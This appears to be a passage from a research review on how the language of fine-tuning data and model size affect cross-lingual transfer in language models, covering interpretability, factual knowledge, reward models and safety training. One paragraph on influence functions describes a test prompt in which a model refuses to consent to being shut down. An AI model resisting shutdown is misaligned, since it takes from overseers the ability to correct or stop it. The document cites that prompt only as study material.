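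*A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* reports average ratings for the smaller Aya model in the single-task English-only setting from three separate sets of experiments: 3.64, 3.74 and 3.71. These ratings differ by up to 0.10 between experiments, which is more than the 35B model's total gain of 0.08 from adding other languages.

That gain also compares one English-only run with the best of seven mixtures. If the 35B ratings vary as much as these three did, the best of seven equally good mixtures would beat a single run by about 0.07 on average. So there is no good evidence that other languages helped the 35B model follow instructions in the single-task experiments. The smaller model's gain looks more reliable, although it falls from 0.24 to 0.18 when measured against the average of the three English-only results.

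Results for individual languages can be much less stable. When the researchers increased the data from 2,000 to 5,000 examples per added language, the 35B model's accuracy on Spanish mathematics fell from 67% to 44%, while on Portuguese mathematics it rose from 69% to 75%. Someone studying only a few target languages could easily mistake such a change for an effect of the source language.

Larger models might also vary less from run to run. If so, the measured spread between source languages would shrink with model size even if the true differences stayed the same. Checking this requires several seeds at every model size, not just the smallest.

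### Larger models or better pretraining?

Larger models often differ from smaller ones in more than size. Meta trained the two smaller LLaMA models on 1 trillion tokens and the 32.5B model on 1.4 trillion. Nearly all of the fall in LLaMA's source spread came between the 13B and 32.5B models, so the additional training could have contributed to it along with the increase in size.

The Pythia and BLOOM models allow a fairer test because models of every size within each family had the same amount of pretraining text. In Ye and colleagues' results, leaving out Urdu, Swahili and Thai, the source spread fell as the models grew, from 13.4 to 8.7 points in Pythia and from 17.7 to 15.6 in BLOOM. This suggests size alone can make some difference, but BLOOM's spread hardly changed with size when Swahili and Thai were included.

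Pretraining can have a much larger effect than size. The study of Aya also included the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is about as large as the smaller Aya model but probably saw less text in other languages. After fine-tuning on English instructions alone, the average ratings were:

| Model | English | Seven other languages | Gap to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.05 | 2.30 | 1.75 |
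| Aya 7B | 4.19 | 3.56 | 0.63 |
| Aya 35B | 4.58 | 4.22 | 0.36 |

The two smaller models were almost equally good in English, but Llama was far worse in the other languages. The gap was 1.12 smaller for the similarly sized Aya than for Llama, and another 0.27 smaller for an Aya model five times as large. Some of Llama's deficit must come from replies in the wrong language, which were automatically rated 1. Llama also gained more from added languages, by up to 0.49 in instruction following and 26 points in mathematics.

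The spread between source languages can also shrink without a change in model size. It was 13.4 points on XNLI for mBERT but only 3.7 for mT5-Base, whose encoder is about the same size. Anyone who compared an old small model with a new large one would mistake all such improvements for effects of size.

A convincing test would use models of several sizes, all pretrained on the same text, and fine-tune each one separately in many source languages with several seeds. Longpre and colleagues trained models that come close to meeting the first requirement, but they measured how well the models predict text in each language rather than their task performance after fine-tuning.

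The available comparisons also use models much smaller than the largest ones. LLaMA 32.5B is the largest model in the experiments that compared single source languages, and Aya 35B is only slightly larger. Two of the studies of written answers fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter models, but neither compared single source languages.

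## Why would the choice matter less in a larger model?

There are three plausible reasons. A larger model may represent meaning in a form shared across languages, so what it learns in one language carries over to others. Fine-tuning may mostly teach the format of a task, which examples in any language can convey. Or the model may already be so good at the task that fine-tuning in any language can add little.

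Each explanation has some evidence behind it, and they can all be true at once. They make different predictions, however:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Shared representations | Languages share more of the internal processing in larger models, and source languages become more alike even on new and difficult tasks |
| Format | Related and unrelated languages gain about equally, and other ways of correcting the format give similar gains |
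| Headroom | Fine-tuning adds little in any language, and the differences return on harder tests |

### Do larger models share more between languages?

Anthropic's researchers looked for shared processing inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They described the work in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which appeared in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. The method has three steps:

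1. A second network re-expresses the model's internal activity as a set of features. Each feature tends to become active for one recognisable concept, such as smallness.
2. The researchers ask the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and trace which features led to each answer.
3. They replace some features with others and check whether the answer changes as expected.

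Features for smallness and for opposites were active in English, French and Chinese, while separate features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in French and Chinese too. If fine-tuning changes what such shared features do, the change should affect every language in which the model uses them.

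The sharing was incomplete. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three. The replacement features also had to be about four times their normal strength before the answer changed.

To compare models, the researchers recorded which features were active in a paragraph and in its translation, and calculated

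overlap = (features active in both) ÷ (features active in either).

If an English paragraph activates 60 features, its French translation activates 50, and 30 are common to both, the overlap is 30 of the 80 distinct features, or 0.375. Unrelated paragraphs provided a baseline, since some features are active in almost any text.

Overlap between languages was highest in the middle layers. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The increase was especially large between Chinese and English or French, which use a different script from Chinese. Of the source languages that caught up in the largest LLaMA model, Thai and Urdu also use non-Latin scripts, but Swahili does not. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and the larger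 one may also have had better training.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the overlap measure rises with the length of the text, which could mean that it partly counts irrelevant features. They therefore compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, but in unrelated paragraphs they overlapped less. This suggests that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes the text. The result is preliminary, but it makes the measure more credible.

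### Tracing an answer back to English text

Influence functions give a similar result across four model sizes. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if its training data contained one more copy of a particular passage. It approximates the effect on the model's parameters, because retraining the model for every passage would take far too much compute.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), researchers applied influence functions to pretrained models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They used two English prompts, each paired with a response. In one, a person asks the model to consent to being shut down, and it refuses. For each model, they found the ten English training passages that most increased the probability of the response. They then translated the prompt and response into Korean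 and Turkish and measured the influence of the same ten passages on the translations.

In the smallest model, the English passages had almost no influence on the Korean and Turkish responses. Their influence grew steadily with model size.

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) explains that in the smallest model, the most influential passages shared phrases with the response, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. A Korean translation contains none of those words. In the largest model, the passages were about related ideas, such as survival instinct, which can carry over into another language. This may be why the choice of source language matters less in a larger model.

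This is good evidence that larger models generalise more easily from English, although it covers only two prompts and concerns pretraining rather than fine-tuning. All the passages were in English, so it can't show whether Korean passages would have become as useful as English ones.

### Sharing doesn't always grow with size

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied how models make a verb agree with its subject in 29 languages. They looked at attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. For example, they ran a model on a Spanish prompt with "yo" (I) and saved the output of each head. They then ran it on the same prompt with "tú" (you), replaced one head's output at a time with the saved one, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the "yo" form of the verb.

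This produced a map of the important heads for each language. Among languages that conjugate their verbs, the maps had an average correlation of 0.59. English matched these languages better in the third person singular ("she eats"), where its verbs also change, than in other forms.

In a comparison of several sizes of BLOOM, Qwen 2 and Gemma 2, from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, the similarity between languages rose with size in some model families but levelled off or hardly changed in others. Verb agreement, the task tested, is simple, so small models may already share most of what they can across languages.

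The amount of processing shared across languages tended to increase during the pretraining of one BLOOM model, while instruction tuning had no consistent effect on it. This suggests that the sharing comes mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning uses it without adding much.

### Similar representations may not be enough

Representations can also become more similar without making transfer possible. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models each trained on a single language. The models' representations of matching sentences grew more similar as the training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, but fine-tuning one model could not improve another because they were separate.

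*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes matching distances from matching directions. Two maps of a city can show the same distances even if one is upside down, but directions such as "go up, then left" will work on only one of them. Transfer requires a model to represent the same information in the same directions in both languages.

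They tested this with small models trained on two artificial languages, which had the same abstract structure but different words. A simple classifier learned to read that structure from the model's representations of one language, and the researchers then applied it to the other. If the training text never mixed the languages, the classifier transferred poorly, however much text there was. It transferred well once the model had seen enough sentences that combined the two. The amount of text needed followed a simple rule:

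text needed ∝ 1 ÷ (share of phrases switched into the other language)

If switching is ten times rarer, the model needs ten times as much text.

Real languages share names, numbers and borrowed words, so the rule may not apply to them exactly. But the rule suggests another reason why large models might transfer better. Developers usually train them on more text, which would include more mixed-language passages, so the benefit could come from the text rather than the number of parameters. Consistent with this, the source spread is smaller in Llama 3.1 than in Llama 2, which is about the same size but was trained on far less text.

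### Does working through English make English a better source?

Some evidence suggests that the shared representation is closest to English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) used a logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its earlier layers to show what word it would produce if it stopped there. When models wrote French, German, Dutch or Mandarin, words that carried much of the meaning first appeared in a form close to English. The paper also steered the models by adding vectors to their internal activity, and vectors calculated from English text worked better than vectors from the language in use.

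Most of the fine-tuning results do not show English to be the best source language in such a model, even though English examples would presumably act on this representation most directly. English was seldom the best source in the broad comparisons, and it was among the worst for LLaMA in natural language inference. The steering result does fit the prediction that English would be best.

Models may also produce English more directly than other languages. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features had stronger direct links to English words than to French or Chinese ones, which depended more on language-specific features. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes English as the default output of an otherwise multilingual system. Fine-tuning on English could strengthen the direct links to English words and leave the shared features largely unchanged. That might explain both weak transfer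 and replies in English, but it is speculative because the study did not include fine-tuning the model.

If a model converts every language into the same English-like form, fine-tuning examples in any language it understands well would probably have similar effects. The source language would then matter less, and English would have no particular advantage.

Models also differ in how much they rely on English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found processing shared across languages even in models trained without English or any other dominant language. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026), estimates of the internal language changed little between subjects such as art and science, but how they changed from layer to layer could differ greatly between models.

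Models also differ in how often they explicitly translate into English. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents that could translate a task into English before doing it. Qwen 3 used 50.5% of its tool calls for translation, while a model from the Indian company Sarvam used 18.0%. Removing the translation step made answers less consistent across languages in the three models that relied on it heavily, but not in the one that used it least.

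### Arabic examples and seven models

The best test of the format explanation is *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom, 2026), which examines whether Arabic examples help most in languages related to Arabic. If fine-tuning mainly teaches a format, the examples should help about equally in related and unrelated languages.

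The task was Belebele, in which a model reads a passage and chooses one of four answers. The training set had 4,800 examples, 800 in each of six Arabic dialects. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune seven models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They tested the models on 100 other questions in three languages related to Arabic (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three unrelated ones (Japanese, Korean and French). They took the digit from 1 to 4 with the highest probability as the model's answer.

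The last column of the table gives the gain from a separate experiment, in which the original models reasoned step by step before answering, without any fine-tuning:

| Model | Accuracy before tuning | Accuracy after tuning | Gain, related languages | Gain, unrelated languages | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 88.2 | 90.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3 | 78.8 | 35.7 | 31.3 | 41.0 |
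| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.5 | 80.5 | 30.7 | 13.3 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0 | 84.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2 | 75.2 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.0 | 76.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 | |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 72.8 | 74.2 | 4.0 | −1.3 | |

GPT-OSS-120B gained 33.5 points on average, while DeepSeek-V3.1 gained only 2.3. GPT-OSS-120B improved by 44 points in Hebrew, but also by 33 in French and 32 in Korean.

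The related languages gained more points, but they started lower, at an average of 59.9% compared with 82.7% for the unrelated ones. After adjusting for this, Haj Ahmed and colleagues found that the related languages gained 8.2 points less than the unrelated ones. Hebrew, whose script works similarly to Arabic's, had no clear advantage either.

### Format or headroom?

Starting accuracy explained 47.9% of the variation in the gains. The fitted line was

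gain = 40.65 − 0.448 × starting accuracy,

which predicts a gain of 27 points for a model that starts at 30% and almost none for one that starts at 90%.

Most of the relationship between starting accuracy and gain comes from the two GPT-OSS models, so it supports the headroom explanation less than it appears to. Among the other five models, starting accuracy explains only about 14% of the variation in gain, according to a calculation from the published scores. Starting 10 points lower adds about half a point to the expected gain in those five, compared with 4.5 points across all seven.

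Individual results distinguish the two explanations more clearly. Qwen3-8B started at 44% in Amharic, so it had 56 points of room to improve, but it gained nothing. GPT-OSS-120B started at 58% in French and gained 33 points. Qwen3-8B's Amharic was probably too weak, and Arabic examples couldn't fix that. GPT-OSS-120B's French was evidently good enough, but the model needed help to give its answer in the required form.

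The final scores also suggest that fine-tuning brought out what each model could already do in a language and seldom took it much further. In French, the seven models started between 58% and 93% and all finished between 89% and 92%. In Amharic, six of the seven finished between 42% and 55%, whether they had gained 23 points or none.

The reasoning experiment supports this. It changed no parameters, yet GPT-OSS-120B gained 41.0 points and GPT-OSS-20B gained 22.8, not far from their gains from fine-tuning. Both models must therefore have already had the ability to answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B hardly benefited from either method.

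However, similar gains from reasoning and fine-tuning don't prove that the two methods correct the same weakness. Reasoning can also help a model find answers it would otherwise miss. Qwen3-8B gained 16 points in Maltese from reasoning but lost 2 from fine-tuning. The written reasoning often stated the answer, so the model then only had to copy it. The GPT-OSS models normally reason before they answer, and they may have started so low because the test required an immediate answer.

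Haj Ahmed and colleagues used only Arabic as a source, so their results can't show that French or Korean examples would have worked as well. If the models mainly learned to answer with the right digit, they should have been able to learn that from other languages too. But the instructions around each question were always in Arabic, even when the passage was in French. Following Arabic instructions was part of the format, and the models might have learned it less well from examples in another language.

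The results also don't show a simple effect of size. GPT-OSS-120B gained more than GPT-OSS-20B because it started lower, and the Qwen models gained very little whether they had 4 or 32 billion parameters. The format explanation predicts that the choice matters less in larger models only if those models already know more of the task and have only the format left to learn. The LLaMA results fit this, since the smallest model barely learned two tasks from Chinese examples, while the larger ones learned them well.

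Fine-tuning can change much more than format, though. Dobler and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen 3 reasoning models on Telugu puzzles hurt their performance on hard mathematics far more than fine-tuning on English puzzles in the same format did.

### Where headroom falls short

Limited room for improvement must be a factor when a strong model is tested on an easy benchmark. DeepSeek-V3.1 started at 88.2% on Belebele, so no source language could have added more than 11.8 points.

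But headroom can't explain the clearest decline in source spread. LLaMA's spread in natural language inference fell by almost half, even though the best source language gave an average accuracy of only 74.7% in the largest model. Thai, Swahili and Urdu became better sources while the best sources still had plenty of room to improve. The larger model may have connected these languages better to the others, or it may have interpreted the examples more accurately.

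If large models seem to perform equally well across languages only because tests are too easy, differences should remain on harder tests. They did in *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), which tested four Qwen 3.5 models on agent tasks in 11 languages. The tasks were hard enough that a 35-billion-parameter model completed only 10.5% of them on average. Larger models, with up to 397 billion parameters, did better overall, but the gap between languages did not close. This is only indirect evidence about source languages, because the study compared test languages, but it is a reason to doubt that size alone removes differences between languages.

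### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The explanations are compatible. Even the format explanation requires some sharing between languages, because the model has to apply in French a format it learned in Arabic. Better sharing during pretraining could also raise a model's scores in every language before fine-tuning, leaving less room for improvement.

The test of model size proposed earlier, with the same pretraining text for every size, could also separate them if the models had something new to learn:

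1. Teach all the models the answer format in every test language, using questions they can already answer.
2. Teach each model the rules of an invented game, with a separate copy for each source language. No model can know the rules in advance, so all of them start at chance.
3. Test the copies in languages that never served as sources.

The format would then be familiar, and every model would start with the same headroom. The game should be hard enough that even the largest model doesn't reach the maximum score. The comparison should be among copies that learned the game equally well in their source languages. If the source spread still fell with model size, shared representations would be the best explanation. If it stayed the same, format or headroom would be a more likely cause of the declines in earlier studies.

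*LiveCLKTBench* (2025) provides a partial answer, because it measures the transfer of knowledge rather than of a format. Larger models transferred more knowledge in every model family, but the improvement slowed at larger sizes. The gains were clear for films and sports, while scores for music were already high and differed little with size. So knowledge transfer seems to grow with model size, but a test can detect less of that growth when scores are already high.

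A less demanding experiment would test only the format explanation. Researchers could fine-tune GPT-OSS-120B on the Arabic questions with randomly shuffled answers. The examples would still show that the answer should be a digit from 1 to 4, but not which digit is correct. If most of the 33.5-point gain remained, that portion would have to come from the format.

The shared-representations explanation also needs a test that holds model size fixed. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* reports only a correlation between alignment and transfer. *AlignX* (2025) changed alignment directly, by giving LLaMA-7B extra training that brought its representations of other languages closer to English, and this improved transfer between languages. The next step would be to fine-tune the original and aligned models in the same set of source languages. If the choice of source language mattered less in the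 aligned model, size could not be the reason, because both models are the same size.

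## Does a small difference between source languages mean that learning is independent of language?

A small difference between source languages doesn't show that a model has learned something independent of language. The average result can be the same for every source while the model does much worse in some target languages than in others. New facts are the clearest case, because models often can't use a fact in one language after learning it in another. Training in preferences and conduct transfers better, but still unevenly.

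### The argument, step by step

If fine-tuning in Spanish, Thai or English gives nearly the same result everywhere, it is natural to think that the model has learned the task itself and not its wording in one language. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Every source language gives about the same average result across target languages.
2. So every target language does equally well, whatever language the examples were in.
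3. So the examples change the model in the same way internally, whatever their language.
4. So the model has learned the task independently of language.

An invented table shows why the second step doesn't follow from the first:

| Fine-tuned in | Tested in English | Tested in German | Tested in Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| German | 80 | 80 | 50 | 70 |
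| Swahili | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 |

The source spread is zero, but the score in Swahili is 20 points higher with Swahili examples than with the others. Real results can look similar. In Dobler and colleagues' work with puzzles, 11 source languages gave similar average gains, but Swahili was by far the best source for improving results in Swahili.

The third step is also doubtful, because training in two languages can give similar gains on a task but damage other skills by different amounts, as training on English and Telugu puzzles did.

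A model can also partly do most of these tasks before fine-tuning. A new fact is a stricter test, since the model can learn it only from the training text.

### New facts often stay in one language

*LiveCLKTBench* uses facts about films, songs and sports matches that appeared after the models' original training data ended. The researchers trained six models on documents in English, French, Spanish, Japanese or Mandarin, then asked multiple-choice questions in all five languages. They calculated

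transfer = (questions right in both languages) ÷ (questions right in the training language).

The average score ranged from 0.57 for OLMo 2 7B to 0.75 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Each question had four options, so random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. If *t* is the share of facts that transfer and the model guesses the rest, the score is t + (1 − t) ÷ 4. By this rough correction, only about 42% to 66% of the facts transferred.

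Transfer was weaker for Japanese and Mandarin than for the three European languages. Facts also often transferred better from Japanese to English than from English to Japanese. The scores for music may be too high, because some answers are easy to guess. For example, in a question about the recurring theme of a popular song, the first option is "love and longing".

Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026), in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, used invented people instead. They gave 400 Polish names a birth year, a death year and a home city, and fine-tuned models on English questions and answers about all of them. For half of the people, the training data also included the answers in the target language, so the models could learn the format there. The test asked about the other half in the target language, with no options to choose from. The table shows the percentage of correct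 answers for three sizes of Llama 3:

| Language of the questions | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 36.1 | 36.0 | 46.8 |
| Italian | 34.1 | 38.5 | 46.1 |
| Polish | 37.1 | 27.5 | 27.9 |
| Chinese | 24.9 | 18.3 | 26.6 |
| Japanese | 23.2 | 12.6 | 14.9 |
| Average | 31.1 | 26.6 | 32.4 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the average rose by about 1 point, but the gap between the best and worst target languages grew from 14 points to 32. The largest model was better than the smallest in French and Italian but worse in Polish and Japanese. Training stopped once a model had learned the facts well enough, so the larger models may have needed fewer repetitions, which could have affected transfer. English was the only source language in these runs, so they didn't test whether another source would have done better.

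More text in the target language helped in some cases. A version of Llama 8B with extra pretraining on Polish answered 42.4% of the Polish questions, up from 27.9%. Extra Japanese text raised the Japanese score by about 4 points, while extra Chinese text made almost no difference.

Well-known facts give a much more favourable impression. Llama 8B answered about half of Lasik and colleagues' questions about real people correctly in English. It also answered 86% to 91% of those same questions correctly in each of the other languages. (This is a calculation from the published scores. The paper's overlap figures seem to be shares of the correct answers in the other language, because some would be impossible as shares of the correct English answers.)

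### Did the model transfer the fact or learn it twice?

A model may reproduce a fact in two languages because its training text contained the fact in both. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, controlled for this by removing facts from the training text. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its pretraining on Persian. They chose 500 facts and made several versions of the Persian text, including one that omitted every sentence mentioning the subjects of those facts.

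The test offered five possible answers, with wrong ones that were close to the truth. The table shows how often the model was right in Persian about facts it got right in English:

| Persian training text | Right in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| No sentences mentioning the subject | 39.9% |
| No sentences mentioning both the subject and the answer | 48.9% |
| All sentences | 59.7% |

When the Persian training text never mentioned the subjects, the model scored only 12 points higher than one that had never trained on Persian. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text didn't lower the score, so the missing facts must have caused the drop. The 48.9% result shows how easily a less strict test can overstate transfer, because a model can pick up a fact from sentences that never state it directly.

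Transfer also depended on how often the subject appeared in English. It was close to the baseline for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, but reached 46% to 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. The model is very small by current standards, and Persian and English use different scripts, so a larger model or a closer pair of languages might do better.

Larger models have had similar difficulties. *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 on general-knowledge questions. GPT-4 answered 81.8% correctly in English, but only 68.6% when the question and its four options were in a random mixture of five languages.

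Some of that drop comes from a bias towards English answers. Models did worst when only the correct option was in another language. When only one wrong option was in another language, they did better than on the all-English test because they tended to avoid that option.

Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned models on English text about Harry Potter and about invented authors. The models still answered questions on these subjects best in English. The result for the invented authors is less reliable, because they compared every response with an English reference answer, which would penalise a correct answer in French.

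Training on text that switches between languages can improve a model's access to facts it already has. Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on general Wikipedia text, either in English or with short passages translated at random into other languages. With five English examples in the prompt, the original model answered 51.0% of the mixed-language questions correctly, compared with 50.4% after training on English text and 54.5% after training on mixed text. Accuracy on English questions stayed at about 65%, so the mixed text probably helped the model connect languages rather than teaching it new facts.

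### Preferences transfer well on average

Preference training teaches a model which answers people prefer. Developers often use human ratings to train a separate reward model that scores answers, and then use the scores to improve the main model. The source language is the language of the rated answers.

*Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate reward model on ratings of summaries in each of six languages, then used every reward model to improve summaries in all six. In one method, the main model wrote 64 summaries and the reward model picked the best. In the other, the main model learned from the reward model's scores through reinforcement learning.

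The table shows how often a larger language model preferred the improved summary to an ordinary one, averaged over the six target languages. A score of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Language of the ratings | Best of 64, judged by PaLM 2 | Best of 64, judged by GPT-4 | Reinforcement learning, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.2 | 61.9 | 59.0 |
| German | 59.4 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Turkish | 59.1 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
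| Spanish | 58.9 | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| Vietnamese | 56.7 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| Russian | 55.5 | 55.8 | 56.2 |

With PaLM 2 as the judge, the reward models did about as well in other languages (58.8%) as in their own (58.7%), but results varied by 7.7 points across source languages. They varied even more across target languages, from 50.9% for English summaries to 66.5% for Russian ones. Some of that difference may reflect the quality of the ordinary summaries used for comparison in each language.

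English was the best source for all six targets by this measure, though it also had 14,031 ratings, while each other language had fewer than 9,000. The ranking of the sources changed with how the reward model was used. When GPT-4 was the judge, the Vietnamese reward model was the worst at picking summaries but the best for reinforcement learning. Human judges saw the same reversal in English, preferring the summaries that the Vietnamese model had picked only 52.3% of the time, but those from reinforcement learning 66.2% of the time.

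A reward model for another language sometimes worked better than one for the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that this happens because reward models learn flaws specific to their own language, which is nearly the opposite of language-independent learning. A Spanish reward model may wrongly favour certain Spanish words, and a model writing in Spanish can exploit this. A model writing in German has little opportunity to use those words, so the flaw does less harm. The evidence for this is weak, because word counts explained only slightly more of the variation in scores when a reward model judged its own language (65%) than when it judged another (63%).

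### An average can hide opposite results

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, used the same 86,000 examples in every language, with machine translations of the English originals. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B to recognise the better of two answers. The table shows how many points the English-tuned Llama model gained or lost compared with the one fine-tuned in the language of the test:

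| Language of the test | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +7.2 | +2.0 | +1.3 | +6.9 | +4.3 |
| Italian | +7.6 | +6.8 | +0.2 | +9.4 | +6.0 |
| Korean | +0.2 | +0.6 | +3.4 | +12.9 | +4.3 |
| Chinese | −14.0 | +4.1 | +1.4 | +26.7 | +4.6 |

On average, English examples helped about equally in all four languages, but in Chinese they were much better for reasoning and much worse for chat. In Chinese chat, the English-tuned model was right only 54.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Qwen had the same pattern in Chinese, losing 11.1 points in chat and gaining 16.9 in reasoning.

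Translation probably accounts for some of English's advantage. Only the English examples were originals, and the reasoning tests include mathematics and computer code, which are easy to damage in translation. But translation doesn't explain the poor results in Chinese chat. A developer who looked only at the average would choose English for a Chinese chatbot and get a worse judge of ordinary conversation.

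### Safer conduct in some languages than in others

Training on English examples can also change how a model behaves in many languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation. They trained models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the harmless continuation more probable relative to the toxic one without a separate reward model.

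They then had each model continue toxic prompts in 17 languages, 25 times per prompt. mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, produced at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of the prompts before training and 3.9% afterwards. For Llama 3 8B, the figure fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. Llama's smaller relative improvement probably isn't due to model size, because the researchers adjusted all of mGPT's parameters but trained only a small set of added ones for Llama.

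The benefit in mGPT was smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Since Li and colleagues trained only on English, their results can't show whether Hindi or Korean examples would have worked as well overall.

Refusal training does allow a comparison of source languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues started with versions of Llama 3.1 that usually complied with harmful requests, and used DPO to teach them to refuse. They had 2,889 examples in each of 12 European languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies, averaged over six languages with plenty of training data and six with less:

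| Training examples | 8B, more data | 8B, less data | 70B, more data | 70B, less data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| The six languages with more data | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Training on English examples alone made both models much safer. But the larger model still gave harmful replies to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with almost none in English. Training on all 12 languages brought both figures below 2%. The smaller model did better with English alone than with all 12 languages, even though the mixture had 12 times as many examples.

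English examples therefore aren't always enough for a larger model, although two models are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also fine-tuned the 8B model separately in each language. Fine-tuning in English led to the fewest harmful replies across languages, and French also did well. Latvian and Lithuanian were the worst sources and tended to be the most difficult targets too.

Transfer can also vary between models of similar size. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) evaluated Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B after safety training only in languages with plenty of data. In one multilingual test, Gemma 2 9B gave harmful replies to 1.2% of the prompts and Qwen3-8B to 5.9%. Qwen3-8B's rate was 23.4% in a second test.

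### Does the model change in the same way internally?

Li and colleagues found good evidence that English training can act on parts of a model that several languages share. In mGPT, they identified 36 neurons (small units inside the network), out of 196,608, that made toxic words more probable. Some of these neurons promoted words with similar meanings in several languages at once.

Manually reducing the activity of these 36 neurons lowered average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032 across the 17 languages. English preference training also reduced the neurons' activity in every language. The training therefore did more than teach the model to avoid certain English words.

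Although the mechanism was shared, toxicity fell more in languages that mGPT represented more like English, with a correlation of 0.73. Prompts in languages it represented less like English may not activate the shared neurons in the same way, so changing those neurons would have less effect.

Different source languages can also change a model differently when the examples have the same content. Hong and colleagues gave their reward models the same passages in five languages and compared the resulting internal vectors. Their measure was

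similarity = σ₁ ÷ (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅),

where the σ values are the strengths of the five main directions in the vectors, from strongest to weakest. The result is close to 1 if the vectors for all five languages point almost the same way.

English examples changed this similarity least from its value in the original model, while Korean examples increased it most. Hong and colleagues think English transfers well because fine-tuning on it preserves distinctions the original model had already learned. More similar representations may not always help, since a model can lose useful information when its representations become too alike. But the Korean examples were machine translations, so their quality could have caused some of the change.

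Neither study tests the third step of the argument directly. Li and colleagues used only one source language, and Hong and colleagues' models differed in both their scores and their representations. A better test would be to train separate copies of mGPT on the same preference examples in English, Korean and Hindi, then select copies with equal scores in every target language. If training had reduced the activity of the same neurons in all of them, that would be much stronger evidence that the source language did not affect what the model learned.
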